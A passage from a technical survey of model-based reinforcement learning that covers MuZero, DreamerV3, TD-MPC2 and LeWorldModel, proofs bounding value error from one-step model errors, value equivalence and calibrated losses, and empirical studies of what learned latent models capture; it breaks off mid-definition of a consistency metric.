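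For training, the algorithm takes a stretch of recorded play, computes the hidden state at step $t$, and applies $g$ five times with the actions that the agent really took, without showing it any further images. The loss adds up the errors at every stage:

$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The target $u$ is the observed reward. The value target $z$ is the final result in a board game, and in Atari it is the sum of the next few rewards plus an estimate of what follows. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The target $\pi$ for the action probabilities comes from a tree search, which MuZero runs before each move:

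1. The search starts from the hidden state of the current position and moves down a tree of imagined actions, favouring those with a high estimated value or a high probability under $\mathbf{p}$, and those it has tried less often.
2. When it comes to an action that it has not tried from that point, it applies $g$ to get a new hidden state and $f$ to evaluate it.
3. It passes the result back up the tree, updating the estimated value of every action on the path.
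4. After 800 such simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, it counts how often it tried each action in the current position.

If 50 simulations are split 30, 15 and 5 among three actions, the search policy is 60%, 30% and 10%. MuZero picks its move from that distribution. Training then adjusts $\mathbf{p}$ to match the distribution, so that the next search starts from better guesses.

MuZero's loss has no term for reconstructing the image, and Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the hidden state need not match the environment's true state. The requirement that a model get rewards and values right, whatever else it gets wrong, is called value equivalence. It is an advantage when a shadow moves across the building's walls, because MuZero can ignore the shadow, whereas Dreamer has to encode it to reconstruct the image.

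The drawback appears when rewards are rare. Until the robot first reaches the dock, every reward and return in the data is 0. MuZero's representation function could map all ten rooms to one hidden state and still predict these perfectly, and the search would have no basis for choosing one action over another. Dreamer's reconstruction loss would still separate the rooms. Neither method gets the robot to room 10, but Dreamer would have a useful latent state by the time the robot arrived.

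MuZero matched AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. On the 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's after 20 billion frames. A version that reused old data more heavily reached a median of 731% after 200 million frames. DreamerV3 later outperformed MuZero with that same number of frames.

In the original experiments, MuZero's search in Go stayed as strong as search with the true rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping after about 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, where the policy network alone chooses the move. A high Atari score is therefore weak evidence that the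 learned dynamics are accurate.

### TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel

In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) developed a world model for continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers such as motor torques. Like MuZero's, the model has no network that reconstructs the image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified form of its loss as three squared errors, for the reward, the value and the next latent state. The third is $\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - \mathrm{sg}(z_{t+1})\rVert^2$. An encoder that gave every image the same code could make this term zero, but the reward and value terms penalise such an encoder if rewards vary. To act, the agent searches over short sequences of actions in the latent space. It outperformed other agents across 104 tasks with one set of hyperparameters, and Hansen and colleagues also trained a single agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks. *Deep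 Reinforcement Learning* counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness and reliability in deployment as open problems.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, present a smaller model that learns without any rewards. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. Its training data are fixed recordings of images and actions. A vision transformer encodes each frame as a vector $z_t$, a predictor estimates the next vector from the recent ones and the actions, and the loss has only two terms:

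$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

Because the model has no reward to predict, the first term alone would let the encoder give every image the same vector, a failure known as collapse. The second term prevents this by requiring the vectors in a batch, $Z$, to be spread out like a round multidimensional bell curve. Checking this directly is hard in many dimensions, so the algorithm projects the vectors onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether each one-dimensional projection is normally distributed. Maes and colleagues claim provable protection against collapse, but this protection does not limit the errors in predicting the vectors.

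A person supplies an image of the goal. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts the latent state each would lead to, keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal's vector, and samples again around those. The agent carries out the first few actions, then takes a new image and plans again, because prediction errors accumulate over a long sequence. Maes and colleagues tested the model on four simulated tasks, including pushing a block into position and moving between two rooms. Its success rate at block-pushing was 18% higher than PLDM's, the closest earlier method. Planning was up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder.

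### The theorems' assumptions in these benchmarks

The theory of block MDPs assumes a small, finite set of latent states. Go and Atari have finitely many states, but too many for the bounds to be useful. A Go board has up to $3^{361}$, or about $10^{172}$, arrangements of stones, and the 128 bytes of memory in an Atari console allow about $10^{308}$ configurations. Robot control has continuous states, and every Minecraft world is new. The deep models represent states as vectors rather than as entries in a list, so what they learn about one situation can carry over to similar ones. Just ten of DreamerV3's 64-valued variables have about $10^{18}$ combinations, without counting the recurrent part of the state. An agent with such a state almost never returns to exactly the same one, so it cannot use the visit counts that BRIEE's exploration bonus relies on.

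The assumption that the state can be decoded from a single observation holds almost exactly in chess and Go, fails in Atari ball games, and fails badly in Minecraft, where most of the world is out of view. Dreamer compensates with the memory in its recurrent state, and MuZero does so by passing past observations to its representation function. TD-MPC2 stacks several recent frames for the same purpose. Hafner and colleagues found this step in its code but not in its paper, and judged it crucial to the algorithm's performance on images.

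The designers of the Minecraft task also brought it closer to decodability by adding a record of the agent's progress to the observation. Each milestone is rewarded only once per episode, so the agent has to know which ones it has already reached. The record lists the largest quantity of each item the agent has held so far. Dreamer 4 has only 9.6 seconds of memory in an hour-long episode.

Realizability means that the networks can represent the true encoder and dynamics. It cannot be checked in any of these benchmarks except by luck, so network size serves as a proxy. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 with between 12 million and 400 million parameters, and larger versions scored higher and needed less data. This suggests that the smaller networks were not expressive enough, although they may only have been harder to train. Some model designs also rule out realizability in certain environments.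 For example, MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it cannot represent a wheel slipping or gripping as two separate outcomes.

The gap is widest in exploration. HOMER and MusIK build policies to reach every latent state, while DreamerV3 relies on an entropy bonus. With 25 actions, a uniformly random policy receives a bonus of just under 0.001 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for a Minecraft milestone. The bonus keeps the agent from settling too early on one behaviour, but does not direct it towards places it has not seen. On a 100-step combination lock with no intermediate rewards, the agent would act more or less at random. Dreamer did better overall than earlier agents on BSuite, which includes some tests of exploration, but its gains were largest in coping with rewards of different sizes.

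Dreamer 4 and LeWorldModel rely on other people's exploration. Maes and colleagues say their recordings need not show good behaviour as long as they "sufficiently cover the environment dynamics". This is an informal version of the theory's coverage condition, and it doesn't define a ratio that could be computed.

Finally, the theorems assume an oracle that solves each training problem, but the practical systems take a fixed number of gradient steps, about 1.5 million for DreamerV3 on an Atari game. Taking more steps on the same data raised DreamerV3's scores, so the default amount of training stops short of the optimum. Methods that use a stop-gradient may have no optimum to reach. Maes and colleagues point out that such training does not in general minimise any well-defined objective. Their own loss is easier to analyse because it avoids the stop-gradient.

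### What "no guarantees" means

MusIK's theorem gives a sufficient number of episodes, even if that number is impractically large, but no theorem does so for practical systems such as Dreamer and MuZero. Researchers choose how long to train these systems based on benchmark conventions and available computing power. Hafner and colleagues, for example, stopped at 50 million frames on ProcGen because of the computation required. If a run fails, researchers cannot tell from theory whether twice the data would be enough.

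All ten Minecraft runs succeeded. If each run had less than a 74% chance of success, ten successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to expect a high success rate from further runs of the same program on the same version of the game.

There is also no bound on the world model's error. A low training loss means that the model's average error on its training data is low, but the actor chooses actions that look good inside the model, and those may lead to states with little training data. Without a bound on the one-step error, there is also no bound on the error after 15 imagined steps.

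It is also unknown how far an agent is from the best policy, because benchmark scores only compare it with other agents and with people. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* lists 10,977 points for DreamerV3 in the Atari game Alien, compared with 7,128 for an experienced human. But MuZero scored 56,835 and the human record is 251,916, so DreamerV3 earns less than 5% of a score known to be possible in that game, even though it beat MuZero on the benchmark overall.

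*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception in a much simpler setting. It proves that a method resembling MuZero's finds a near-optimal encoder and controller from a finite amount of data if the system is linear and stable, its noise is Gaussian and its costs are quadratic. Random control inputs are enough to explore such a system.

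## What can be proved about the training losses used in practice

Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC2 train their models on prediction errors over one or a few steps, then choose actions by the long-run reward the model predicts. Researchers can measure those errors on recorded data, but they want to know how much reward the resulting policy loses. Theorists can connect the two under certain assumptions, and those assumptions determine how much of a practical system the proofs cover.

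### From one-step errors to value errors

Suppose for the moment that the robot in the ten-room building can see which room it is in. Let $V$ be a policy's true value, and $\hat V$ its value in a learned model with transition probabilities $\hat P$ and rewards $\hat r$. To compare them, picture an episode that runs in the real building for the first few steps and in the model after that. Switching one step later replaces a single predicted reward and transition with real ones. Adding up the changes from all the switching points gives an exact formula:

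$$\hat V - V = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\hat r(s_h,a_h) - r(s_h,a_h) + \sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'\mid s_h,a_h) - P(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\big)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

The average is over the situations the policy encounters in the real environment, and $\hat V_{h+1}$ is the value the model assigns to the next state. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the inner sum is at most the total variation distance between the predicted and the true next state. One-step errors therefore add up over the episode. Theorists call results of this kind simulation lemmas, and *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh.

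For example, suppose the wheels slip 5% of the time in the model, when the true rate is 10%. The one-step error is 0.05, so the bound over nine moves is 0.45. The actual error is only about 0.24, because the best policy's value is $0.95^9$, or 0.63, under the model and 0.39 in reality. In an episode with 20 or more moves, the same one-step error would give a bound of at least 1, which is useless because no value can be wrong by more than 1.

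Training measures a model's errors on recorded data, but the formula uses its errors in the situations that the new policy meets. For example, a model might be perfect except in room 8, where it puts the onward door on the wrong wall. A robot that wanders at random is in room 8 at step 8 in about 3 of every 100,000 episodes, so the model's average error on the robot's data for that step is only 0.00003. A policy that plans with this model gets to room 8 by step 8 in 48% of episodes, drives toward the wrong wall and never earns the reward.

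Planning tends to select policies that are affected by such errors, because a policy looks good in the model if the model overestimates its reward. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) illustrates this with an environment with four regions. In one region every action earns a negative reward, and the policy that collects the data almost never goes there. Errors about that region hardly affect the training loss, so the model may assign a reward of 20 to one of its states. The best policy in the model then goes straight to that state.

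Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy in the model and $\pi^\star$ the best in reality. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^\star$ in the model, the loss from using it is at most

$$V(\pi^\star) - V(\hat\pi) \le \big[V(\pi^\star) - \hat V(\pi^\star)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The model must not be too pessimistic about $\pi^\star$ or too optimistic about $\hat\pi$. The agent can detect excessive optimism by running $\hat\pi$ and adding up the rewards. It can't test for pessimism about $\pi^\star$ this way because it doesn't know $\pi^\star$. This is why so much of the work in the provable algorithms goes toward coverage.

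When an agent sees images, its model predicts codes $z = \phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is the encoder. The formula stays exact with codes in place of states, as long as the policy also chooses its actions from the codes. The one-step error is the gap between the model's probabilities for the next code and the true probabilities of the code the encoder will produce from the next image. Self-prediction trains on exactly this error, and the formula doesn't require the codes to match the rooms. DeepMDP (2019) was an early latent method with these two training losses, one for the reward and one for the next code. Delgrange and colleagues describe such losses as central to many later systems, including Dreamer.

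Under this formula, even a low loss can guarantee little. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $D$ nats limits the total variation distance to $\sqrt{D/2}$. DreamerV3 stops penalising the divergence below 1 nat, which allows a distance of up to 0.71 per step. After two steps the bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible distance. A DreamerV3 model could therefore reach the lowest possible dynamics loss and still have no useful guarantee from this argument, even on the states in its training data.

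### Assuming that the model is accurate everywhere

One way to deal with unvisited states is to assume that the model's error is small in all of them. Timor and colleagues do this for training in imagination. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ be the largest distance between a predicted and a true next state, and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ the largest error in a predicted reward, over all states and actions. For environments without randomness, and with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, they prove that

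$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change with their inputs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_r = 1$ and $L_f = L_\pi = 0.5$, the bound multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by about 42. A reward error of 0.01 then shifts the value by at most 0.1, and a dynamics error of 0.01 shifts it by at most 0.42.

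The result holds only if $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$, meaning that a small displacement must shrink from step to step after discounting, even once the policy has reacted to it. Few robots satisfy this condition. If the next position is the current position plus a displacement that the policy chooses, $L_f$ is 1. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, $L_\pi$ must then be below about 0.003, so moving the robot by a metre can change its chosen displacement by at most about three millimetres, which is too little to steer. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the condition fails.

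They compared the bound with the actual value error in 525 small simulated systems. The bound always held, but its median size was 286 times the actual error for their synthetic systems and 29 times for linear systems with quadratic rewards. In the tightest cases the bound almost equaled the error, so a much smaller bound would have to use more information about the system than these constants contain.

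The formula can also guide how to spend a data budget. Timor and colleagues assume that each error falls as a power of the number of samples, and work out the split between transition samples and reward labels that minimises the bound. If both errors fall as one over the square root of the sample size, from the same starting level, then with the constants above and equal costs the best split is about 2.6 transitions per reward label. If a label costs ten times as much as a transition, as it might when a person has to supply it, the ratio rises to about 12. Because the bound is loose, these ratios are more useful for showing which way to shift the split than for setting it exactly.

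The same authors show that random errors in reward labels that average zero make the updates of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, noisier but do not bias them. A systematic error in the reward model does bias them, and averaging over more imagined trajectories doesn't remove the bias.

The theorem is hard to apply to Dreamer because nobody can measure the model's worst-case error. Training data shows the error only on situations it covers, and Minecraft generates new worlds, so the agent will meet situations it doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes a deterministic environment, whereas Dreamer's model samples its next state.

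### Keeping the policy close to the data

Delgrange and colleagues instead restrict how much the policy can change in each update. The new probability of every action must be between $2-C$ and $C$ times the old one, for some $C$ between 1 and 2. With $C = 1.2$, an action that had a probability of 25% can move to anything from 20% to 30%.

This helps with coverage because, after nine decisions, no state can be more than $1.2^9$, or about 5, times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. In the ten-room building, the ratio between the best policy and random wandering was 262,144. The protection weakens as episodes get longer, and after 100 decisions the limit is about 80 million, although a policy comes near it only if it makes the largest allowed change at every step.

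The limit also protects against a mistake in the encoder. In another example, the agent passes through state $s_2$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and $s_3$ with probability $\epsilon$, and its encoder gives both the same code. It nearly always takes action $a_1$, after which the two states have the same value, so the shared code does no visible harm. Action $a_2$ earns 2 in $s_2$ and $-2/\epsilon$ in $s_3$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a 1% chance of trying $a_2$, the agent wins 2 in about nine episodes per thousand and loses 20 in one. If it sees a few wins and switches to $a_2$ for good, it earns an average of $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 20 = -0.2$. If each update can raise the probability of $a_2$ by at most a factor of 1.2, ten updates bring it to about 6%. The agent then loses 20 in about six episodes per thousand and can learn to separate the two states before it commits to $a_2$.

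Delgrange and colleagues prove that if an agent always chooses the best policy within the limit, the policy's value never falls and converges to the optimum, provided there are finitely many states and actions and the starting policy gives every action some probability. For learned models, they also prove that if the reward and transition losses are small on the current policy's data, the model stays accurate for policies within the limit, and a policy improvement in the model carries over to the real environment up to an error that those losses control. Small losses also keep states with different values apart in the latent space.

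The resulting algorithm, DeepSPI, combines the two losses with a regularised policy update related to PPO's. It reportedly matches or exceeds PPO and DeepMDP on the 57 Atari games. Of the results discussed here, this one comes closest to connecting a theorem about learned models with a program that plays Atari from pixels.

The theorems assume idealised updates that that program does not perform. The convergence proof assumes that the agent knows the exact advantage of every action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average. On a 100-step combination lock, a random policy has a tiny but positive chance of earning the final reward, so exact advantages would eventually lead to the solution. An agent that estimates advantages from episodes would almost certainly never see that reward. The theorems guarantee that the policy does not get worse, but they do not bound the number of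 episodes it needs to become good.

### Self-prediction and the collapsed encoder

Neither approach helps an agent that has found no reward. Until the first reward, MuZero can merge all the rooms without making a wrong prediction, and self-prediction does not prevent the same collapse in a combination lock. A model can use a single code for every observation, predict that this code always follows itself, and predict a final reward of 0. Until the agent opens the lock, the model is wrong only about any small trap rewards. Amortila and colleagues use this example to show that self-prediction alone can leave an agent stuck for exponentially long.

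They repair it by adding optimism. Their learner fits a decoder $\hat\phi$ and a latent model $\hat M$ together, by keeping the following quantity small:

$$\sum_h \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_h(\hat M,\hat\phi)\big] + \frac{1}{\kappa}\big(J^\star - \hat J\big).$$

$\Delta_h$ measures the gap between the predicted and actual distributions of the reward and next code, using the squared Hellinger distance. $J^\star$ is the best achievable value in the real environment, and $\hat J$ is the best value in the learned model. The learner doesn't know $J^\star$, but it is a constant, so the term favours models that predict a high reward. A larger $\kappa$ weakens this preference. On the lock, the collapsed pair has no prediction error but predicts no reward, so its loss is $1/\kappa$, while the true decoder and model have a loss of 0. A model that predicts a reward without evidence also has a low loss at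 first, but if the agent tries to collect the reward and it is not there, the new data raise the model's prediction error.

The rest of the procedure follows their reduction for revealed states, with the optimistic objective in place of the revealed states. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner refits $\hat\phi$ and $\hat M$ to all the data so far. It then runs a fresh copy of the latent algorithm, which can be any algorithm designed for visible states, for $K$ episodes on the codes from $\hat\phi$ to obtain a policy.

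At the end, the agent picks one of the $T$ final policies at random, together with its decoder. The agent uses $\hat M$ only to find a good decoder, and the latent algorithm never uses it, but the proof relies on it. Because the prediction error is small, the sequences of codes look almost as if $\hat M$ had generated them, so the latent algorithm finds a policy that is nearly optimal for $\hat M$. Because of the optimism, the best achievable return in $\hat M$ is about as high as in the real environment, or higher. A policy that nearly achieves this return in the real environment is therefore nearly optimal there too.

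The expected shortfall is at most

$$c_1\,\text{Risk}(K) + c_2\,\kappa\,\frac{K}{T}\,\text{Est}(T) + c_3\,\frac{KH}{\kappa},$$

where the $c_i$ are constants, $\text{Risk}(K)$ is the latent algorithm's worst expected shortfall over the candidate latent models after $K$ episodes with visible states, and $\text{Est}(T)$ bounds the total of the optimistic objective over all rounds. The bound uses the worst candidate because codes are arbitrary labels. Nothing in the data distinguishes the true model from one that swaps the names of rooms 3 and 7, and the latent algorithm has to cope with either.

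Balancing these terms gives the number of episodes the guarantee requires. For a target of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a typical latent algorithm, whose shortfall falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, needs about $K = 100$ episodes per round. Reducing the last term to 0.1 then takes $\kappa = 1{,}000H$. In Amortila and colleagues' implementation of the learner, $\text{Est}(T)$ grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so the middle term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and reducing it to 0.1 takes $10^{12}$ rounds, before factors for the size of the problem. The total is $10^{14}$ episodes. In general, the requirement grows as $1/\varepsilon^{14}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 16,384. When latent states were revealed after each episode, it grew as $1/\varepsilon^5$.

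The remaining factors are $H^3$, the number of actions, a coverage coefficient and the square of a logarithm that measures the size of the sets of candidate functions. For the ten-room building, the first three multiply to at most 40,000. The logarithm is on the order of $HS^2$, or 1,000, so its square is about a million. The full bound is then about $4 \times 10^{24}$ episodes, for a problem that a tabular algorithm could solve quickly if the robot saw room numbers.

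Part of this logarithm comes from an extra assumption, that the learner has another set of models that can represent the true dynamics as blurred by an imperfect decoder. For example, if a candidate decoder confuses rooms 3 and 7 in a tenth of the images, the true distribution of its codes contains that confusion, and some model in the set must be able to represent it. Such a set always exists for block MDPs, but in other problems the designer has to supply it.

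Computing time is a more basic obstacle. Amortila and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can implement the optimistic objective efficiently. It requires searching for a decoder and a model that fit the data and also predict a high reward, which is much harder than following the gradient of a prediction loss. They expect, but do not prove, that an agent with exploratory data could drop the optimism. Dreamer 4 and LeWorldModel already start from recorded data, so such a proof would apply more directly to practice.

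### Models that only need to get values right

MuZero's loss has no term for the next code. In theory, a model that predicts values correctly can be enough. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, call a model proper value equivalent for a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment, from every state. If the set contains all policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. The proof takes one line. For any policy $\pi$, and with tildes for values in the model,

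$$v_\pi = \tilde v_\pi \le \tilde v_{\hat\pi} = v_{\hat\pi},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. The equalities hold because the model gets every value right. Grimm and colleagues show that it is enough to include the policies that act without randomness.

Many models can satisfy this condition, because they can differ on anything that does not affect the reward. A model can leave out a shadow on the wall, and also a person in the corridor if the reward does not depend on people. Its accuracy therefore holds only for the reward used in training.

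The condition on policies is hard to meet. Even if the robot always makes the same choice in the same room, there are $4^{10}$ policies for the building, about a million. If the set omits the only optimal policy, the model may undervalue it, and planning will then return a worse one. MuZero gets its value targets from the policies it has followed, so the theorem does not cover those it has not tried.

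Grimm and colleagues also deal with the fact that an agent trains with an imperfect value estimate $v$. For a policy $\pi$, let $\mathcal{T}^n v$ be the expected reward over $n$ real steps plus the estimate $v$ for what follows, and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^k v$ the same for $k$ steps in the model. They prove that

$$\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^k v_\pi\rVert_\infty \le (\gamma^k+\gamma^n)\lVert v_\pi - v\rVert_\infty + \lVert \mathcal{T}^n v - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^k v\rVert_\infty.$$

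The left-hand side is the model's largest error about the policy's value. The last term resembles MuZero's value loss, which compares the model's prediction after a few steps with real rewards plus an estimate of the remaining value. With $k = n = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.997$, the bound multiplies the estimate's error by 1.97, so an error of 0.1 adds almost 0.2. Grimm and colleagues use this connection to argue that, under mild assumptions, MuZero minimises an upper bound on the model's value error. A change to MuZero based on the analysis gave a small but significant improvement on Atari.

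### When the lowest loss belongs to a wrong model

In that inequality, $\mathcal{T}^n v$ is an average over everything that could happen, but a training example contains only one thing that did happen. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that this causes trouble when the model itself is random. In its simplest form, the loss draws a next state $\hat s'$ from the model and compares its value with that of the real next state $s'$:

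$$\big(V(\hat s') - V(s')\big)^2.$$

Suppose the real next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true model also samples a state worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the real outcome, so the two values differ half of the time and the expected loss is 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has a loss of only 0.25. It has the right average value, so it is as good as the true model for planning one step ahead. Voelcker and colleagues' proof rules out this case by assuming that no state is worth exactly the average.

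To see the problem, suppose the only available states are worth 0, 0.6 and 1. The expected loss is the sum of the real outcome's variance (0.25), the squared error of the model's average prediction, and the variance of the model's predictions. The table compares three models, and its last column gives the loss after the correction that Voelcker and colleagues propose.

| Model's prediction | Average predicted value | Expected loss | Corrected loss |
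|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 with equal probability (the true model) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 with probability 5/6, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| always 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Every model with the correct average has a loss of at least 0.30, so training instead selects the model that always predicts 0.6. An agent with a safe alternative worth 0.55 would then choose the gamble, which is worth only 0.5. More data would not help, because these are the losses with unlimited data. Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss function uncalibrated.

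The correction draws at least two samples from the model, uses them to estimate the variance of its predictions, and subtracts that variance's contribution from the loss. All models whose average prediction is right then tie for the lowest loss. The corrected loss therefore does not single out the true model, but value equivalence does not require it to.

MuZero uses the same kind of loss to train its value estimates, which causes a problem with random models that the correction does not solve. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be A, which is worth 1, or B, which is worth 0, and a random model predicts these probabilities perfectly. Half of the times the model samples A, the real next state is B, and training pulls the value of A towards 0. With this loss alone, both values settle at 0.5 and the agent cannot tell a good outcome from a bad one. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend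 training the model with the corrected loss and the values with an ordinary value-learning method that starts from real states.

The original MuZero avoids both problems because its dynamics function is deterministic, and the paper lists the loss as calibrated for deterministic models. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model can suffice in a random environment. If the latent space is connected and the value changes continuously across it, then some point in it has exactly the average value, like the state worth 0.5 above. The proof shows only that a suitable one-step model exists, so training may still fail to find it.

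Adding self-prediction can pull such a model away from the correct solution, because squared error trains it to predict the average code, whose value can differ from the average value. If codes 0 and 2 are equally likely and a code $z$ has value $z^2/4$, the average value is 0.5, but the average code, 1, has value 0.25. In general, the average value equals the value of the average code only if value is a linear function of the code, apart from a constant. TD-MPC2 combines a value loss with self-prediction.

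Voelcker and colleagues tested the losses on 1,000 small, randomly generated environments with 50 states, where they could compute the true values. When the environment was nearly deterministic, correcting the model loss made no difference. As randomness increased, the corrected loss with separate value learning gave the smallest value errors. The MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic environments because the models started out highly random. This is consistent with the theory that the model's own randomness causes the error.

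They then ran agents based on an earlier version of TD-MPC2 on seven simulated tasks with humanoid and dog bodies, partly because MuZero's code is closed and its original experiments are extremely expensive to repeat. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid and made less difference on the dog. Stochastic models outperformed deterministic ones on the dog, even though the simulator has no randomness, but a deterministic model did best overall on the humanoid. It is therefore still unknown how much the flaw matters in a large system with a stochastic model.

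### A MuZero-style proof for linear systems

The analyses of value equivalence describe a perfect minimiser of the loss. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Tian and colleagues also show how much data it takes to get close. Their agent applies random controls in a single long run and records the observations and the quadratic costs, such as squared distance from a target.

It then learns its encoder from the costs alone, by fitting a quadratic function of the recent history (the last several observations and controls) to the sum of the next few costs. The fitted function has the form $h^\top N h$, where $h$ is the history, and factoring the matrix $N$ as $M^\top M$ gives an encoder $z = Mh$. The number of clearly positive eigenvalues of $N$ gives the dimension of the latent state, so the user doesn't need to know it in advance. A similar fit one step ahead, with the current control included,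 gives the latent dynamics. Standard equations from control theory then give the controller.

The analysis found a weakness in predicting costs only one step ahead. Rotating the map around the target does not change the squared distance to it, so the encoder may learn the robot's position with north at the top while the dynamics function returns the next position with east at the top. Both predict every cost perfectly, but a controller that combines them pushes the robot in the wrong direction. Tian and colleagues add a regression that aligns the two sets of coordinates. They note that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead, which applies the dynamics function to its own output. They did not analyse that version because it involves high powers of the unknown dynamics matrix.

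With the alignment step, the proven bound on the gap between the learned controller and the best one shrinks as $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the run, up to logarithmic and dimension-dependent factors. Methods that fit the observations directly have the same dependence on $T$ but a better dependence on the dimensions. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to learning from a single cost per step.

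This result does not apply to camera images because it assumes linearity. A robot's position is not a linear function of pixel values, so no matrix $M$ could serve as the encoder. Even if one could, a history of four 64-by-64 colour images has 49,152 numbers, so the matrix $N$ would have about 1.2 billion distinct entries. Each time step gives one equation, so the regression would need more than a billion steps to have a unique solution. The proof also requires a stable system, which settles down when the agent does nothing. Random controls are then a safe way to explore, and together with the noise they excite every direction of the latent state, which is the linear counterpart of coverage. Random controls would not give coverage for a walking robot, which would fall over, or for a lock, which would stay shut.

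## Measurements of what trained latent models have learned

The theorems about training losses bound lost reward in terms of a model's prediction errors, but they don't give the size of those errors in a trained system. Researchers can measure the errors in a simulator by giving it and the model the same actions and comparing the results. They have found models that predict well over a few steps of familiar behaviour but much worse elsewhere, often in agents that earn high rewards.

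### MuZero's model away from its own policy

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on three deterministic environments: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They ran the same actions in each agent's learned model and in the real environment, and compared the total rewards. When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily up to the 5 or 10 steps for which MuZero had unrolled its model in training. The learned models were therefore not fully value equivalent, even for the policy that supplied their training data.

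He and colleagues then tried all 256 possible sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and every sequence of four in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. Models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent developed later, clearly in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but less so in Breakout.

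These errors limit planning because a better plan usually contains actions that the current policy rarely takes. If the model undervalues such a plan, a longer search will not find it.

To measure the effect, He et al. replaced the policy network's suggestions in MuZero's search with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much worse than the same search with the true rules. When they restored the policy network's suggestions, search improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though far less than it would have with a perfect model, and brought no improvement in Breakout.

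The policy network also steers the search away from actions whose outcomes the model predicts poorly. In Cart Pole, searches that followed the policy network had smaller prediction errors, because the actions it favours are the most common in the model's training data. DeepSPI's limit on policy changes has a similar effect. He et al. speculate that MuZero succeeds less because it finds new plans than because the model gives the networks a richer way to represent values and policies. Their results apply to MuZero's original loss, and agents that add self-prediction or reconstruction may behave differently.

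### Faithful models and latent rollout consistency

A model can predict rewards correctly while ignoring most of the environment. Rodrigo Gonzalez Laiz and Steffen Schneider apply a stricter standard in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, a paper of October 2026. They consider environments without randomness, in which action $a$ takes state $s$ to the state $f(s,a)$. Let $r(s)$ be the code that the encoder produces when the environment is in state $s$. The model, with learned dynamics $\hat f$, is faithful if

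$$\hat f(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a)) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

and if $r$ gives different states different codes. The equation means that predicting the next code gives the same result as taking the action and encoding what follows. The condition on $r$ rules out collapsed encoders. It also rules out models that merge states of equal value, even though such a model may be good enough for planning.

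To measure violations of the equation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduced latent rollout consistency, or LRC. The model encodes the start of a recorded episode and then predicts $H$ steps ahead from the recorded actions alone. The score compares its prediction $\hat z_{e,H}$ for episode $e$ with the code $z_{e,H}$ that the encoder produces from the real observations:

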